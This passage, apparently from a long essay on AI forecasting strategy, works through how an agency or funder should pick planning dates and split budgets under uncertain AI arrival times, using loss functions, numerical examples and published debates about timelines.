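Gneiting shows that the quantile rule still holds when the time scale is stretched or compressed, so that losses are no longer linear in years, as long as the same scale applies to both kinds of error. If the agency measured lateness and earliness in logarithms and weighted lateness four times as heavily on that scale, its best date would still be 3.75 years, because taking logarithms doesn't change which arrivals come before the planning date.

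This rule does not hold for some other cost functions. A common one, which van Eijk and Ghosh (2025) consider alongside linear and LINEX loss in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations*, squares the error and then gives one direction more weight. The best date under this loss is an expectile, which depends on how far away the possible arrivals are as well as how likely they are. If the agency squared its errors and gave lateness four times the weight, its best date would be 7.4 years, almost back at the median. The long tail of late arrivals causes this shift, because the loss from being ready 30 years too soon is 900 times the loss from being ready one year too soon. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) reports a related effect, in which the best order depends less on the ratio between the two costs the more steeply both rise.

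To set a date, an agency must say how the harm grows with the size of the error, as well as that being late is "four times as bad" as being early. Assuming that the cost of early readiness grows with the square of the number of years seems hard to justify, because maintaining unused safeguards for 30 years probably costs about 30 times as much as maintaining them for one.

Much of the harm from lateness might also occur soon after the system's release. If criminals could do most of their damage in the first week, an agency a month late would be almost as badly off as one a year late. Fosgerau and Karlström leave out any fixed penalty for lateness and say that their simple results depend on doing so. If the agency keeps its ratio of four but adds a fixed penalty for being late at all, equal to the penalty for being ready ten years too soon, the best date moves from 3.75 years to about 2, by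 which time the chance of arrival is only 6%.

### Preparation that takes years

Work on the safeguards may have to begin long before the planning date. If they take three years to build, an agency with a planning date 3.75 years away has to start within nine months, and one with a date 2.8 years away should have started about two months ago.

When the best date is already out of reach, the agency should start at once. Ehm and colleagues prove that, for losses that make a quantile the best choice, the expected loss never falls as one moves further from that quantile in the same direction. Being ready in three years, the earliest possible date, is therefore at least as good as being ready later. Officials who favor 2.8, 2.5 and 1.9 years would all have to begin today, so they don't need to settle which of those dates is best.

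The building time may also be uncertain. *Setting Planned Leadtimes in Serial Production Systems with Tardiness Costs* (Yano, 1987) studies this problem in factories, which must weigh the cost of holding finished goods against the cost of delivering them late. The agency can extend its rule by choosing a starting date that leaves a 20% chance of the system arriving before the work is done, given the uncertainty in both the arrival date and the building time. If the work is equally likely to take two years or four, the rule still gives a start in about nine months, because the effects of a possible slow project and a possible quick one nearly cancel out.

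### Waiting to learn more

The derivation assumes that the agency picks a date now and keeps to it whatever happens. Fosgerau and Karlström make the same assumption about their traveler, who learns nothing by waiting. They contrast this with real options theory, which deals with the timing of decisions when information improves.

An agency that can react quickly may do better to wait, provided it can tell that the system has arrived or is about to. Suppose it could build the safeguards in one year, starting on the day the system arrives. It would be unprepared for one year, with a loss of 4, compared with an expected loss of 9.5 for the best fixed date. If building took three years, waiting would result in a loss of 12, and the agency should prepare in advance. The 3.75-year date therefore suits an agency whose safeguards take a long time to build and can't be hurried.

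Waiting for a better forecast is a milder version of the same idea. With a three-year project and a 3.75-year planning date, the agency can spend nine months gathering evidence without falling behind. Waiting another 15 months would push the planning date back to five years and raise the expected loss by about 0.3. That could be worthwhile if the agency expected a much better forecast by then, since the added loss is about the same as that from maintaining unused safeguards for four months.

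### An early tail that nobody knows well

An agency that plans for the 10% date relies on a part of the forecast that is hard to check. It takes well over a hundred resolved forecasts to tell whether events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time rather than 5%. Inventory researchers face a similar problem when a shop records its sales but not the customers it turned away. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) examines what such a shop can learn about demand beyond the largest stock it has held. The shop's best order may be larger than that stock.

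Forecasters who agree on the median can disagree widely about how likely a much earlier arrival is. Every forecast in the next table is lognormal with a median of eight years, and only the spread on the logarithmic scale differs. The agency's spread is 0.9.

| Spread | 20% date (ratio of 4) | 10% date (ratio of 9) | 1% date (ratio of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.0 years |
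| 0.9 | 3.75 years | 2.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 1.2 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 0.5 years |

The more late preparation costs relative to early preparation, the more the agency needs an accurate estimate of the forecast's spread. If it trusted a forecast with a spread of 0.6 when the right figure was 1.2, its expected loss would be about 5% higher than necessary at a cost ratio of four, and 48% higher at a ratio of 99.

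Fosgerau and Karlström found the same pattern in over 24,000 records of travel times on a congested road into Copenhagen. They calculated a measure of average lateness, which determines what unreliable travel times cost a driver, for both the real distribution and a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. The bell curve understated this measure by 5% for drivers who accept a 20% chance of being late. It understated it by 28% for drivers who accept only a 5% chance, because very long delays were more common than a bell curve predicts.

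An agency can choose a date without settling the dispute by comparing regret, the extra expected loss relative to the best choice for the true distribution. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) evaluates ordering policies by their worst-case regret. If the agency has a ratio of four and thinks the spread could be either 0.6 or 1.2, planning for 3.75 years limits its regret to about 0.3 in either case.

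## Whether early arrival deserves extra weight in planning

The agency's planning date of 3.75 years rests on the assumption that a year of being unprepared is four times as bad as a year of being ready too soon. Nobody has measured how bad either would be for AI. People instead debate what would make one worse than the other, usually by asking more broadly whether efforts to prepare for AI should concentrate on early arrival more than its probability alone would justify.

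In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives reasons on both sides, finds those for giving early arrival extra weight "a bit stronger", and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast. For the agency, the 30th percentile is five years away, which is also the date it would choose with a cost ratio of about 2.3. Delaney admits this approach is very simplistic, since in theory one should weigh what an action would achieve at every possible arrival date.

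### Less time, fewer people and more danger

If the AI system arrives in three years, only people who are already working on safeguards, or who start soon, can help. If it arrives in 20, many others will have had time to join them. One more person therefore makes up a larger share of the total effort in the early case.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this argument into a formula at a time when, by his account, almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely. He compared AI safety work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the effort, so that going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Each time the total doubles, an extra researcher is worth half as much. This gives

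value of early work / value of late work = P × R × E.

P is the probability of early arrival divided by that of late arrival. R compares how relevant today's work would be in the two cases, and it may favor early arrival because people can foresee the near future better. E is the total effort the problem will eventually receive if AI arrives late, divided by the total if it arrives early.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave him their estimates. The medians were 0.22 for P, 1.5 for R and 10 for E, and their product is 3.3. On these figures, extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. But the individual estimates varied so much that the product ranges from 0.12, using the lowest ones, to 153, using the highest.

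Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work attracts more work, so that 1% more research today means 1% more at every later date. In this model, only the effort so far matters, not future effort, so work on early arrival loses much of its advantage. Using the median estimates, work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models, and tentatively concluded that early arrival deserved more attention than it was getting.

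Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30% if the agency's AI system arrives within 3.75 years, and 5% if it arrives later. The early case contributes 0.2 × 30% = 6 percentage points of risk, and the late case contributes 0.8 × 5% = 4. The earliest fifth of the forecast would then account for 60% of the total risk. Delaney makes this point about people who think a catastrophe is unlikely overall. He notes that the opposite may hold for people who think it is very likely. If almost nothing could prevent a catastrophe after an early arrival, they may do more good by preparing for a late arrival, when they have some chance of preventing one.

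Work on early arrival may still be useful if AI comes late. Forethought's research note on leverage mentions that people who prepare for short timelines also build a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. The agency might similarly use its safeguards on weaker AI systems in the meantime. If this recovered half the cost of being ready too soon, the cost ratio would rise from four to eight, and the planning date would move from 3.75 years to about 2.7.

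Finally, it is easier to switch from a plan for early arrival to a plan for late arrival than the other way round. An agency that prepares for early arrival has time to make a new plan if AI takes longer, but one that prepares for late arrival doesn't have that time if AI arrives early. Delaney mentions an exception for projects such as building a community of experts, which take many years and can't be rushed.

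### Dividing a budget

None of this determines how much the agency should spend. Suppose it has to divide a budget between two programs. One trains emergency staff and helps only if the system arrives within 3.75 years, which has a 20% chance. The other builds a permanent inspectorate and helps only if the system arrives later. The early program has twice the leverage, meaning that a dollar spent on it does twice as much good if the system arrives early as a dollar spent on the inspectorate does if the system arrives late.

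If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and the early program gets a share x of the budget, the agency should maximize

0.2 × 2 × log(x) + 0.8 × 1 × log(1 − x).

Moving a little money from the late program to the early one adds value at a rate of 0.4 / x and loses value at a rate of 0.8 / (1 − x). The two rates are equal when x = 1/3. With equal leverage, the early program's share of the budget would be 20%, the same as the probability of early arrival. Doubling its leverage raises that share to a third.

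If returns are constant, the tenth million dollars does as much good as the first. Each dollar then has an expected value of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in the early program and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in the late one, so the early program should get nothing. If its leverage rose from 2 to more than 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, it should get everything.

| Leverage of the early program | Its share if returns are logarithmic | Its share if returns are constant |
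|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Nothing |
| 2 | 33% | Nothing |
| 4 | 50% | Any share is equally good |
| 8 | 67% | Everything |

The claim that early arrival matters twice as much can therefore justify a large early program or none at all. Logarithmic returns probably describe a large agency better, because the first emergency worker it trains will be more useful than the thousandth. Constant returns suit a small donor, whose gift is too small to change how much good the next dollar does. Such a donor should give to whichever program is better at the time.

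Bias correction instead changes the estimated probability of early arrival. Multiplying every wait by 0.75 raises the chance of arrival within 3.75 years from 20% to 30%. With leverage still at two and logarithmic returns, the early program's share rises from 33% to 46%. Real forecasts have moved by similar amounts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author's probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to a bit below 30%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means AI so good at software engineering that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human engineers than give it up. Replacing Redwood Research's earlier probability with its later one in the agency's budget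 would raise the early share from 26% to about 46%, with no increase in caution.

The example also assumes that each program is useless in the other's case. If half the value of the emergency staff carried over to a late arrival, because they could join the inspectorate, the early program's share would double to two-thirds. Late work can also carry over. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a very incomplete research agenda could help if AI came early, because people could hand it to AI researchers to continue. If a fifth of the late program's value carried over, and none of the early program's did, the early share would fall to a sixth. A case for early work that counts its usefulness after a late arrival should therefore include the carryover from late work too.

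### Where leverage is highest

The twofold leverage was an assumption. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question, in a Forethought note, whether early arrival has an advantage. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, the world looks much as it does now. One of today's leading American companies is probably the first to develop advanced AI, AI then improves very quickly, and no binding international agreement is in place. By 2035, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's, though other companies, or China, may have taken the lead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead, and AI probably improves more slowly once it has automated its own development, which gives institutions more time to react.

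MacAskill and Taylor divide the good that people can do into two parts. One is to reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Its value is

reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future without takeover.

The other is to improve that future, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is

improvement in the future × probability of avoiding takeover.

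Most arguments for concentrating on early arrival consider only how far people could reduce the risk. But preventing a takeover achieves less if the future would then go badly for some other reason. To estimate how much this matters, the two authors each gave probabilities that, after avoiding takeover, the world would also avoid an extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes, leave people with good enough values in charge, and not go wrong as those people refined their values or struck bargains with others. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a rough value for the future, where 1 is close to the best possible:

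| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's estimates are several times higher than MacAskill's, mainly because she thinks it much more likely that people with good enough values would be in charge (57% versus 16% in the 2027 scenario). Yet both value the future most in the 2035 scenario, about 30% more than in the 2027 scenario for Taylor and about 50% more for MacAskill. The earliest scenario loses value mainly because of the risk of extreme power concentration, and the latest mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence.

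Suppose a researcher thinks the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, and could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. She should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If she could reduce it by three points, and the future were worth 1.5 times as much in the 2035 scenario, her leverage in the 2027 scenario would be 3 / 1.5 = 2, as in the agency's budget.

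Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly pass this test, but that funders probably don't. If AI arrives soon, the shortage will be of skilled people, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before then. With more time, funders could support new organizations and perhaps pay for research by large numbers of AIs that humans can still control. They might also have more to spend. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. Forethought therefore advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on scenarios in which AI arrives close to 2035. It tentatively recommends dates such as 2045 to people who want to improve the future in other ways, because the world is more likely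 to survive long enough in those scenarios to benefit from their work.

These estimates are fragile. MacAskill and Taylor describe many of the probabilities as guesses they cannot fully explain, and say that on another day they might easily have put the 2027 scenario highest. Their argument for counting the value of the future doesn't depend on these figures, but the 30% to 50% does, and it is a poor basis for a planning date. It is better evidence that no single amount of extra weight suits everyone. A funder and a researcher with the same forecast and values could still do the most good by preparing for different dates.

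### Who is already hedging

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought also gives different groups different advice, but because of what they are already doing. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. He doesn't expect the uncertainty to go away until AI is already transforming the world, by which time only crude responses would be possible.

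Ord strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to hedge against early arrival. But he thinks professionals already working on AI safety are hedging strongly, and worries that they may have begun to bet on early arrival. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they work on.

The agency's budget shows why both pieces of advice can be right. Suppose governments spend 5% of their AI preparation money on early arrival, and the AI safety community spends 60%. (Both figures are invented.) With a 20% chance of early arrival, twofold leverage and logarithmic returns, the best share for early arrival is a third. If the returns to each group's spending depended only on what that group already spends, the next dollar from governments would do about nine times as much good in an early program as in a late one, while the next dollar from the AI safety community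 would do three times as much good in a late program.

In this method, logarithmic returns already make early work more valuable when few people are doing it. The twofold leverage has to come from something else, such as greater danger, because otherwise the method would count neglect twice.

Ord thinks the AI safety community probably undervalues work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. While deciding whether to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he worried that advanced AI might arrive too soon for the book to matter. AI did not arrive that soon, and he is glad he wrote it. He estimates that a new book would take about five years to have a real impact, and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, which lowers the book's expected value by about 20%. He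 guesses that if someone's best option before considering early arrival takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after considering it.

The 80% holds only if missing an early arrival is no worse than missing a late one. If a finished book would do twice as much good in the early case, the loss is 0.4 / 1.2, or a third. Ord recognizes that AI safety work done now may be worth more because fewer people are doing it, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. Even so, an author should probably write the book if it would do several times as much good as anything else she could write this year.

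Some AI safety researchers accept that AI could arrive within a wide range of dates but still think most people in the field should concentrate on early arrival. They argue that early arrival is riskier and more neglected, that it's easier to make useful plans for a world that has changed little, and that concrete, near-term problems help people think clearly. They also expect work on short timelines to be more useful if AI arrives late than work on long timelines would be if it arrives early.

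One of them gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The gap between this forecast and Ord's accounts for much of their disagreement. With twofold leverage and logarithmic returns, a 50% chance of arrival within five years would justify spending two-thirds of a budget on that scenario, while Ord's 20% would justify a third. With no extra leverage, the shares would be 50% and 20%. The milestones also differ, since AI could automate AI research some time before it doubled the rate of progress in science generally. Ord and his critics would probably get further by comparing their forecasts than by arguing about how cautious to be.

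### The cost of a false alarm

If the agency announced that the AI system would arrive within 3.75 years, the announcement would have an 80% chance of being wrong. If it were wrong, people might ignore the agency's next warning. The agency's cost ratio does not yet include this risk, because it counts only the upkeep of unused safeguards as the cost of being ready too soon.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his AI newsletter, describes the problem from the point of view of someone who believes that powerful AI is coming soon. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had until then advocated "no regret" actions, which are worthwhile whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. Among them were independent testing of AI models, better monitoring of AI's economic effects, and more investment in electricity and chip manufacturing. He thought these would almost certainly be inadequate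 if powerful AI arrived by 2027. But the more drastic steps that might be adequate would be costly mistakes if it didn't:

- Extreme security at AI companies would make work there unpleasant and slow down progress, and the companies might later abandon it.
- Compulsory testing of models before release would add friction and could provoke a political backlash.
- Dramatic public warnings about particular misuses would make people less responsive to later ones if those misuses never happened. They might also give someone the idea.

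Other writers also worry that false alarms will damage credibility. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that exaggerated claims about today's AI will lead the public to ignore warnings when true AGI arrives, as the villagers did in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Ord thinks that if AI takes until 2035, people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence, and he advises them to avoid statements that would discredit them in that case.

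Fear of looking foolish can also lead to too little preparation. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if something has a 1% chance of happening soon, in most of the other 99% of cases it will seem afterwards to have had almost no chance. Few people want to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste of time. He suspected that this discouraged more people from preparing for early arrival than it should, but warned that the field could lose attention if it grew large and seemed confident of an early date.

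The agency can include lost credibility when it estimates the harm from being ready too soon. If that doubles the estimate, the ratio of harm from being late to harm from being early falls from four to two. It should then accept a one-in-three chance that the system arrives before the agency is ready, which moves its planning date from 3.75 years to about 5.4. It can adjust the budget in the same way. If every dollar in the early program did half a dollar's worth of damage to the late one, the early share would fall from 33% to 22%.

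Such damage can also occur without a loss of trust. The Forethought essay gives the example of American controls on chip exports to China, which may slow Chinese AI in the short run but also encourage China to build its own chip industry. By 2035, the controls could have helped China get ahead. Some critics similarly complain that when AI companies cite the nearness of powerful AI as a reason to build it first, they bring it nearer.

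Rules written early may also address the wrong risks. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this is partly why the company first supported laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety tests. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the worst risks. Disclosure would supply the evidence for better rules later.

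Amodei now wants governments to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to be able to block unsafe ones. Clark had listed compulsory testing among the steps that people might regret. Amodei thinks the evidence has since removed much of the doubt, particularly the discovery that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model posed serious cybersecurity risks. But he also worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind AI progress. At the agency's cost ratio of four, waiting a year for clear evidence is worthwhile only if it prevents some expensive mistakes.

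### Plans that suit any arrival date

Given so much disagreement, the agency might look for a plan that doesn't depend on the forecast. A computational physicist recommended this in 2025 after examining the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. He drew six curves that all arguably fit the data on AI's progress at software tasks, and their predictions for the arrival of superhuman AI coders ranged from less than a year away to never. He concluded that people should not base life decisions on such models, and should instead prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid actions that could "blow up in your face" if the models turn out to be badly wrong.

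Defenders of acting on imperfect forecasts reply that doing nothing is also a bet. With a ratio of four, an agency that made no preparations for 15 years would have an expected loss of about 29 under its own forecast, three times the loss from planning for 3.75 years. Defenders also argue that most people are doing too little about AI, and that many of the life changes people make because of short timelines, such as saving less or moving into AI safety work, would not be disastrous if AI came late. These replies show that "avoid actions that might backfire" needs to cover inaction too, though they don't defend the model.

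Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how fast funders should spend, assuming diminishing returns. Strategies that did well across a wide variety of possible worlds also involved spending faster than the community was. One of the model's weaknesses is that it handles research by outsiders poorly, which matters most to people who expect AI to take a long time.

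A harder objection is that good middle paths may not exist. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might seek a job with the current government at once, while someone who expects it in 30 might spend a decade becoming an expert. Doing half of each could be worse than fully committing to either. In the agency's case, suppose that each program needs the whole budget to work properly, and that splitting the money leaves each with only 30% of its full value. The late program alone is worth 0.8, the early one alone 0.4, and the mixture 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.36, so splitting the budget would be the worst of the three choices.

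This is a bigger problem for individuals and small organizations than for large funders. A person can't follow two careers at once, but a foundation can pay one person to prepare for 2028 and another to prepare for 2045. Delaney recommends this kind of specialization even among people with the same forecast. He thinks staff at AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high school students on longer ones.

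The agency's choice of a planning date is easier because it can pick an intermediate date. Suppose its officials cannot agree whether the cost ratio is one, four or nine. The next table shows how much the expected loss would exceed the minimum if they acted on one ratio and another turned out to be right.

| Planning date (ratio assumed) | If the true ratio is 1 | If it is 4 | If it is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
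| 8 years (1) | 0% | 36% | 114% |
| 3.75 years (4) | 16% | 0% | 6% |
| 2.5 years (9) | 27% | 3% | 0% |

Planning for 3.75 years never raises the loss by more than 16%, while planning for the median could more than double it. An official who doubts that early arrival deserves any extra weight could still accept 3.75 years as insurance against being wrong. She would have less reason to accept it if she thought false alarms made planning for too early a date more harmful than planning for too late a one, a possibility the table doesn't include.

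## How a planning date gets mistaken for a forecast

Omar sends a memo telling the agency to be ready for the AI system in 3.75 years. He chose that date because it left only a 20% chance that the system would arrive sooner. An official in another department, who needs a date for her own work, writes that the agency "expects" the system in 3.75 years. A colleague then copies the figure into a spreadsheet column for medians, which implies a 50% chance that the system will arrive by that date. Nobody misreported a belief on purpose, as Omar would have done if he had borrowed Ruth's forecast.

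### Counting the same caution twice

The spreadsheet keeps the agency's spread of 0.9, so replacing a median of 8 years with one of 3.75 multiplies every wait by about 0.47. That is a slightly larger change than Ruth's, with no track record behind it. The chance of arrival within five years jumps from 30% to 63%. If the original forecast is right, the expected Brier score on that question worsens from 0.21 to

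0.7 × 0.63² + 0.3 × 0.37² = 0.32.

Somebody who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% would expect a better score, 0.25.

A second planner, who shares the agency's cost ratio of four, then opens the spreadsheet. She correctly looks up the 20% date and plans for 1.8 years (1.76 before rounding). But on the agency's real forecast, the chance of arrival by then is only 4.6%. Someone working from that forecast would choose the same date only if she thought being late was

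(1 − 0.046) / 0.046 = about 21

times as bad as being early. Neither planner believes that. If a third planner mistakes the second one's date for a median, the error grows again:

| Median in use | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Expected Brier score | Planning date at a ratio of 4 | Ratio that would justify this date on the real forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years (the real forecast) | 30% | 0.21 | 3.75 years | 4 |
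| 3.75 years | 63% | 0.32 | 1.8 years | 21 |
| 1.8 years | 88% | 0.55 | 0.8 years | about 170 |

Applying the rule twice raises a ratio of 4 to 21 for any lognormal forecast, provided the planners keep its spread. On a log scale, such a forecast is a bell curve, and its 20% point lies 0.84 standard deviations below the middle. Applying the rule twice therefore moves the date 1.68 standard deviations below the middle, and only 4.6% of the curve lies below that point. The error grows faster for more cautious planners, since a ratio of 9 applied twice amounts to about 190.

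A small adjustment can have the same effect and be harder to notice. Suppose the forecasters lower their median from eight years to six "to be on the safe side", and a planner with a ratio of four then chooses 2.8 years. She has in effect used a ratio of about seven, but she can't tell, because correcting a real bias could also have produced a median of six years.

The second planner's mistake does only modest harm to the plan itself. If four is the right ratio, being ready in 1.8 years has an expected loss about 8% higher than being ready in 3.75. Her budget is further off, because she expects to maintain unneeded safeguards for about four years on average, when the real forecast implies more than ten. And if the safeguards take three years to build, she will think the project is already 15 months late, when it has nine months to spare. She might then skip some testing or pay to rush the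 work.

The same mistake distorts how the agency splits its budget between the emergency staff, who help only if the system arrives within 3.75 years, and the permanent inspectorate. It raises the probability of such an early arrival in the spreadsheet from 20% to 50%. With twofold leverage and logarithmic returns, the emergency staff's share of the budget rises from one-third to two-thirds. At the correct probability of 20%, the agency would spend two-thirds on them only if the leverage were eightfold.

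### Harm to other people's decisions

Suppose a neighboring country's forecasters have a median of 12 years, with the same spread, and its government thinks a late start is nine times as bad as an early one. That government plans for the 10% date, about 3.8 years away. Anyone who compared the two governments' planning dates would conclude that their forecasters agreed, although the forecasters' medians are four years apart.

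This mistake also distorts averages. If three teams each have a median forecast of eight years, but one submits its planning date of 3.75 years by mistake, the average is 6.6 years. The teams will seem to have moved their forecast more than a year earlier, though none has changed its mind.

Some planners would rather err on the late side. A college that trains people for remote office jobs has to decide when to close the course. Suppose that closing it a year too early, while employers still want the graduates, is four times as bad as running it for a year after AI has taken over the work. The college should then use the 80% date, which is 17 years away on the agency's forecast. If it worked from the spreadsheet, it would close the course in eight years. The false median also affects yes-or-no choices, such as whether to pay for a standby contractor. The agency would pay up to 63% of the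 loss he would prevent, but the real forecast justifies at most 30%.

A planning date can also damage the forecasters' reputation if it passes and the system hasn't arrived. Suppose an official thinks the agency's forecast and a skeptic's are equally likely to be right. The agency gave the system a 20% chance of arriving within 3.75 years, and the skeptic gave it 2%. If it hasn't arrived by then, she should lower her confidence in the agency's forecast only from 50% to 45%. If she had mistaken 3.75 years for the agency's median, she would lower it to 34%.

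Once people suspect a forecaster of padding, they may discount its honest numbers as well. A reader who mistook the agency's true median of eight years for a cautious 20% date would wrongly infer that the median was 17 years.

### A possible date reported as a prediction

Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is about preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. One of its working assumptions is that nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, so "a broad range of timelines, notably including short timelines, are plausible". The paper calls a timeline short if "Exceptional AGI" is developed before the end of the decade. Exceptional AGI is AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper gives no probability that it will be developed by then.

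The forecasts collected to support the assumption disagree. Ajeya Cotra's detailed 2020 model had a median of 2052 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Two years later she moved the median to 2040, with a 15% chance of arrival by 2030. A method that deliberately ignored how AI might be developed gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. By contrast, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029.

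The DeepMind researchers also recalled famous failed predictions, such as Herbert Simon's claim in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. They concluded that people should be cautious about putting a lot of probability on any one course of events.

The researchers concluded that AI developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place at short notice if AI advanced quickly. They therefore concentrated on protections that fit into current methods of building AI, and left out foundational research that might take many years to produce results. This reasoning requires only that the chance of early arrival be too large to ignore, and it would hold about as well if that chance were 15% as if it were 50%.

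The paper also uses 2030 as the end point for its argument that today's approach to AI will keep producing progress. The researchers look five years ahead partly because they could not make well-informed estimates beyond that, and partly because longer plans are difficult in such a fast-moving field.

Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) also based their argument on the stakes in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper. They wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years" and that people must take seriously even a small possibility of harm from such a powerful technology.

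Some press coverage presented this as a forecast. In Fortune, Nolan (2025) accurately quoted the researchers as "highly uncertain" about dates while finding 2030 "plausible", but the headline was *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. NDTV's headline, *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts*, used both "could" and "predicts". Even Clark (2025), a specialist writer, compressed the claim in *Import AI 407*. His headline was "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030", though he called it "a possibility" in the line below.

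A short headline can avoid this problem. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* stated the recommendation in the headline, and the article reported that AGI could "plausibly arrive by 2030".

The difference matters because "plausible" covers a wide range of probabilities. With the agency's spread of 0.9, a 15% chance of arrival within five years implies a median almost 13 years away. A reader who took "plausible within five years" to mean even odds would put the median at five years.

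The Fortune article also compares DeepMind's planning date with a forecast. Nolan described DeepMind's timeline as slightly longer than those of people at other leading AI companies, and cited Dario Amodei, who expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within two to three years. Amodei was giving the date he expected, but the DeepMind researchers were giving a date they could not rule out, so the date they expected might have been earlier or later than his.

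The article reported forecasts that two of the company's founders had published. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, had long given 2028 as his median. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, had said a month earlier that AGI would probably arrive in five to ten years, which made 2030 the early end of his range. The headline was not far from what some people at DeepMind believed, and Legg must have thought arrival by 2030 more likely than not. The paper he signed still claimed only that this was plausible. Co-authors don't have to agree on a median to propose a plan that works for a wide range of dates.

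Hassabis has since spoken of an earlier date. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said in May 2026 that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, which he attributed to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. Since his reason was evidence about AI, he was changing his forecast rather than being more cautious about the same one.

### The year in *AI 2027*

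The date in *AI 2027* began as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, according to a history of his medians that AI Futures Project published with quotations from the time. In November 2023, he gave 2027 as his median for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, which is close to the milestone the agency is worried about. Work on the first draft of the scenario began in January 2024. The following month, he said he expected to need his money within three years, because the chance of AGI would reach 50% at about that point.

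In February 2025, he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of a new forecasting argument by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The scenario came out in April, when 2027 was his mode but no longer his median.

Kokotajlo has said that the team considered setting the story about a year later, but decided against it because the change would have taken a lot of time and hardly altered the implications. He noted his later median in a footnote and mentioned it in an interview, and did not expect people to make much of the difference. The decision was reasonable as a judgment about what readers should do, since plans for AGI in 2027 and in 2028 would be much alike, but many readers wanted to know what the authors expected.

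Lifland explained the choice in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. He said that basically everyone on the team thought 2027 was the most likely year, or close to it, for AI to start automating all human work. His own median for AGI was 2031, and he has said elsewhere that events in the scenario moved at about the 80th percentile of speed. He therefore saw roughly a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast, which matches the 20th percentile the agency chose out of caution. A reader couldn't tell from the title whether 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, his former median or a cautious planner's deadline.

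Some people suspected that the authors had chosen the date for effect. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one person asked whether they really believed the timeline was that short or wanted a date close enough to scare people. Another guessed, more charitably, that they gave transformative AI perhaps a 10% chance by 2027 and thought the public needed to take that chance far more seriously. Kokotajlo replied that he had really believed the timeline was that short, and that he now put the 50% date at the end of 2028, about a year later than before.

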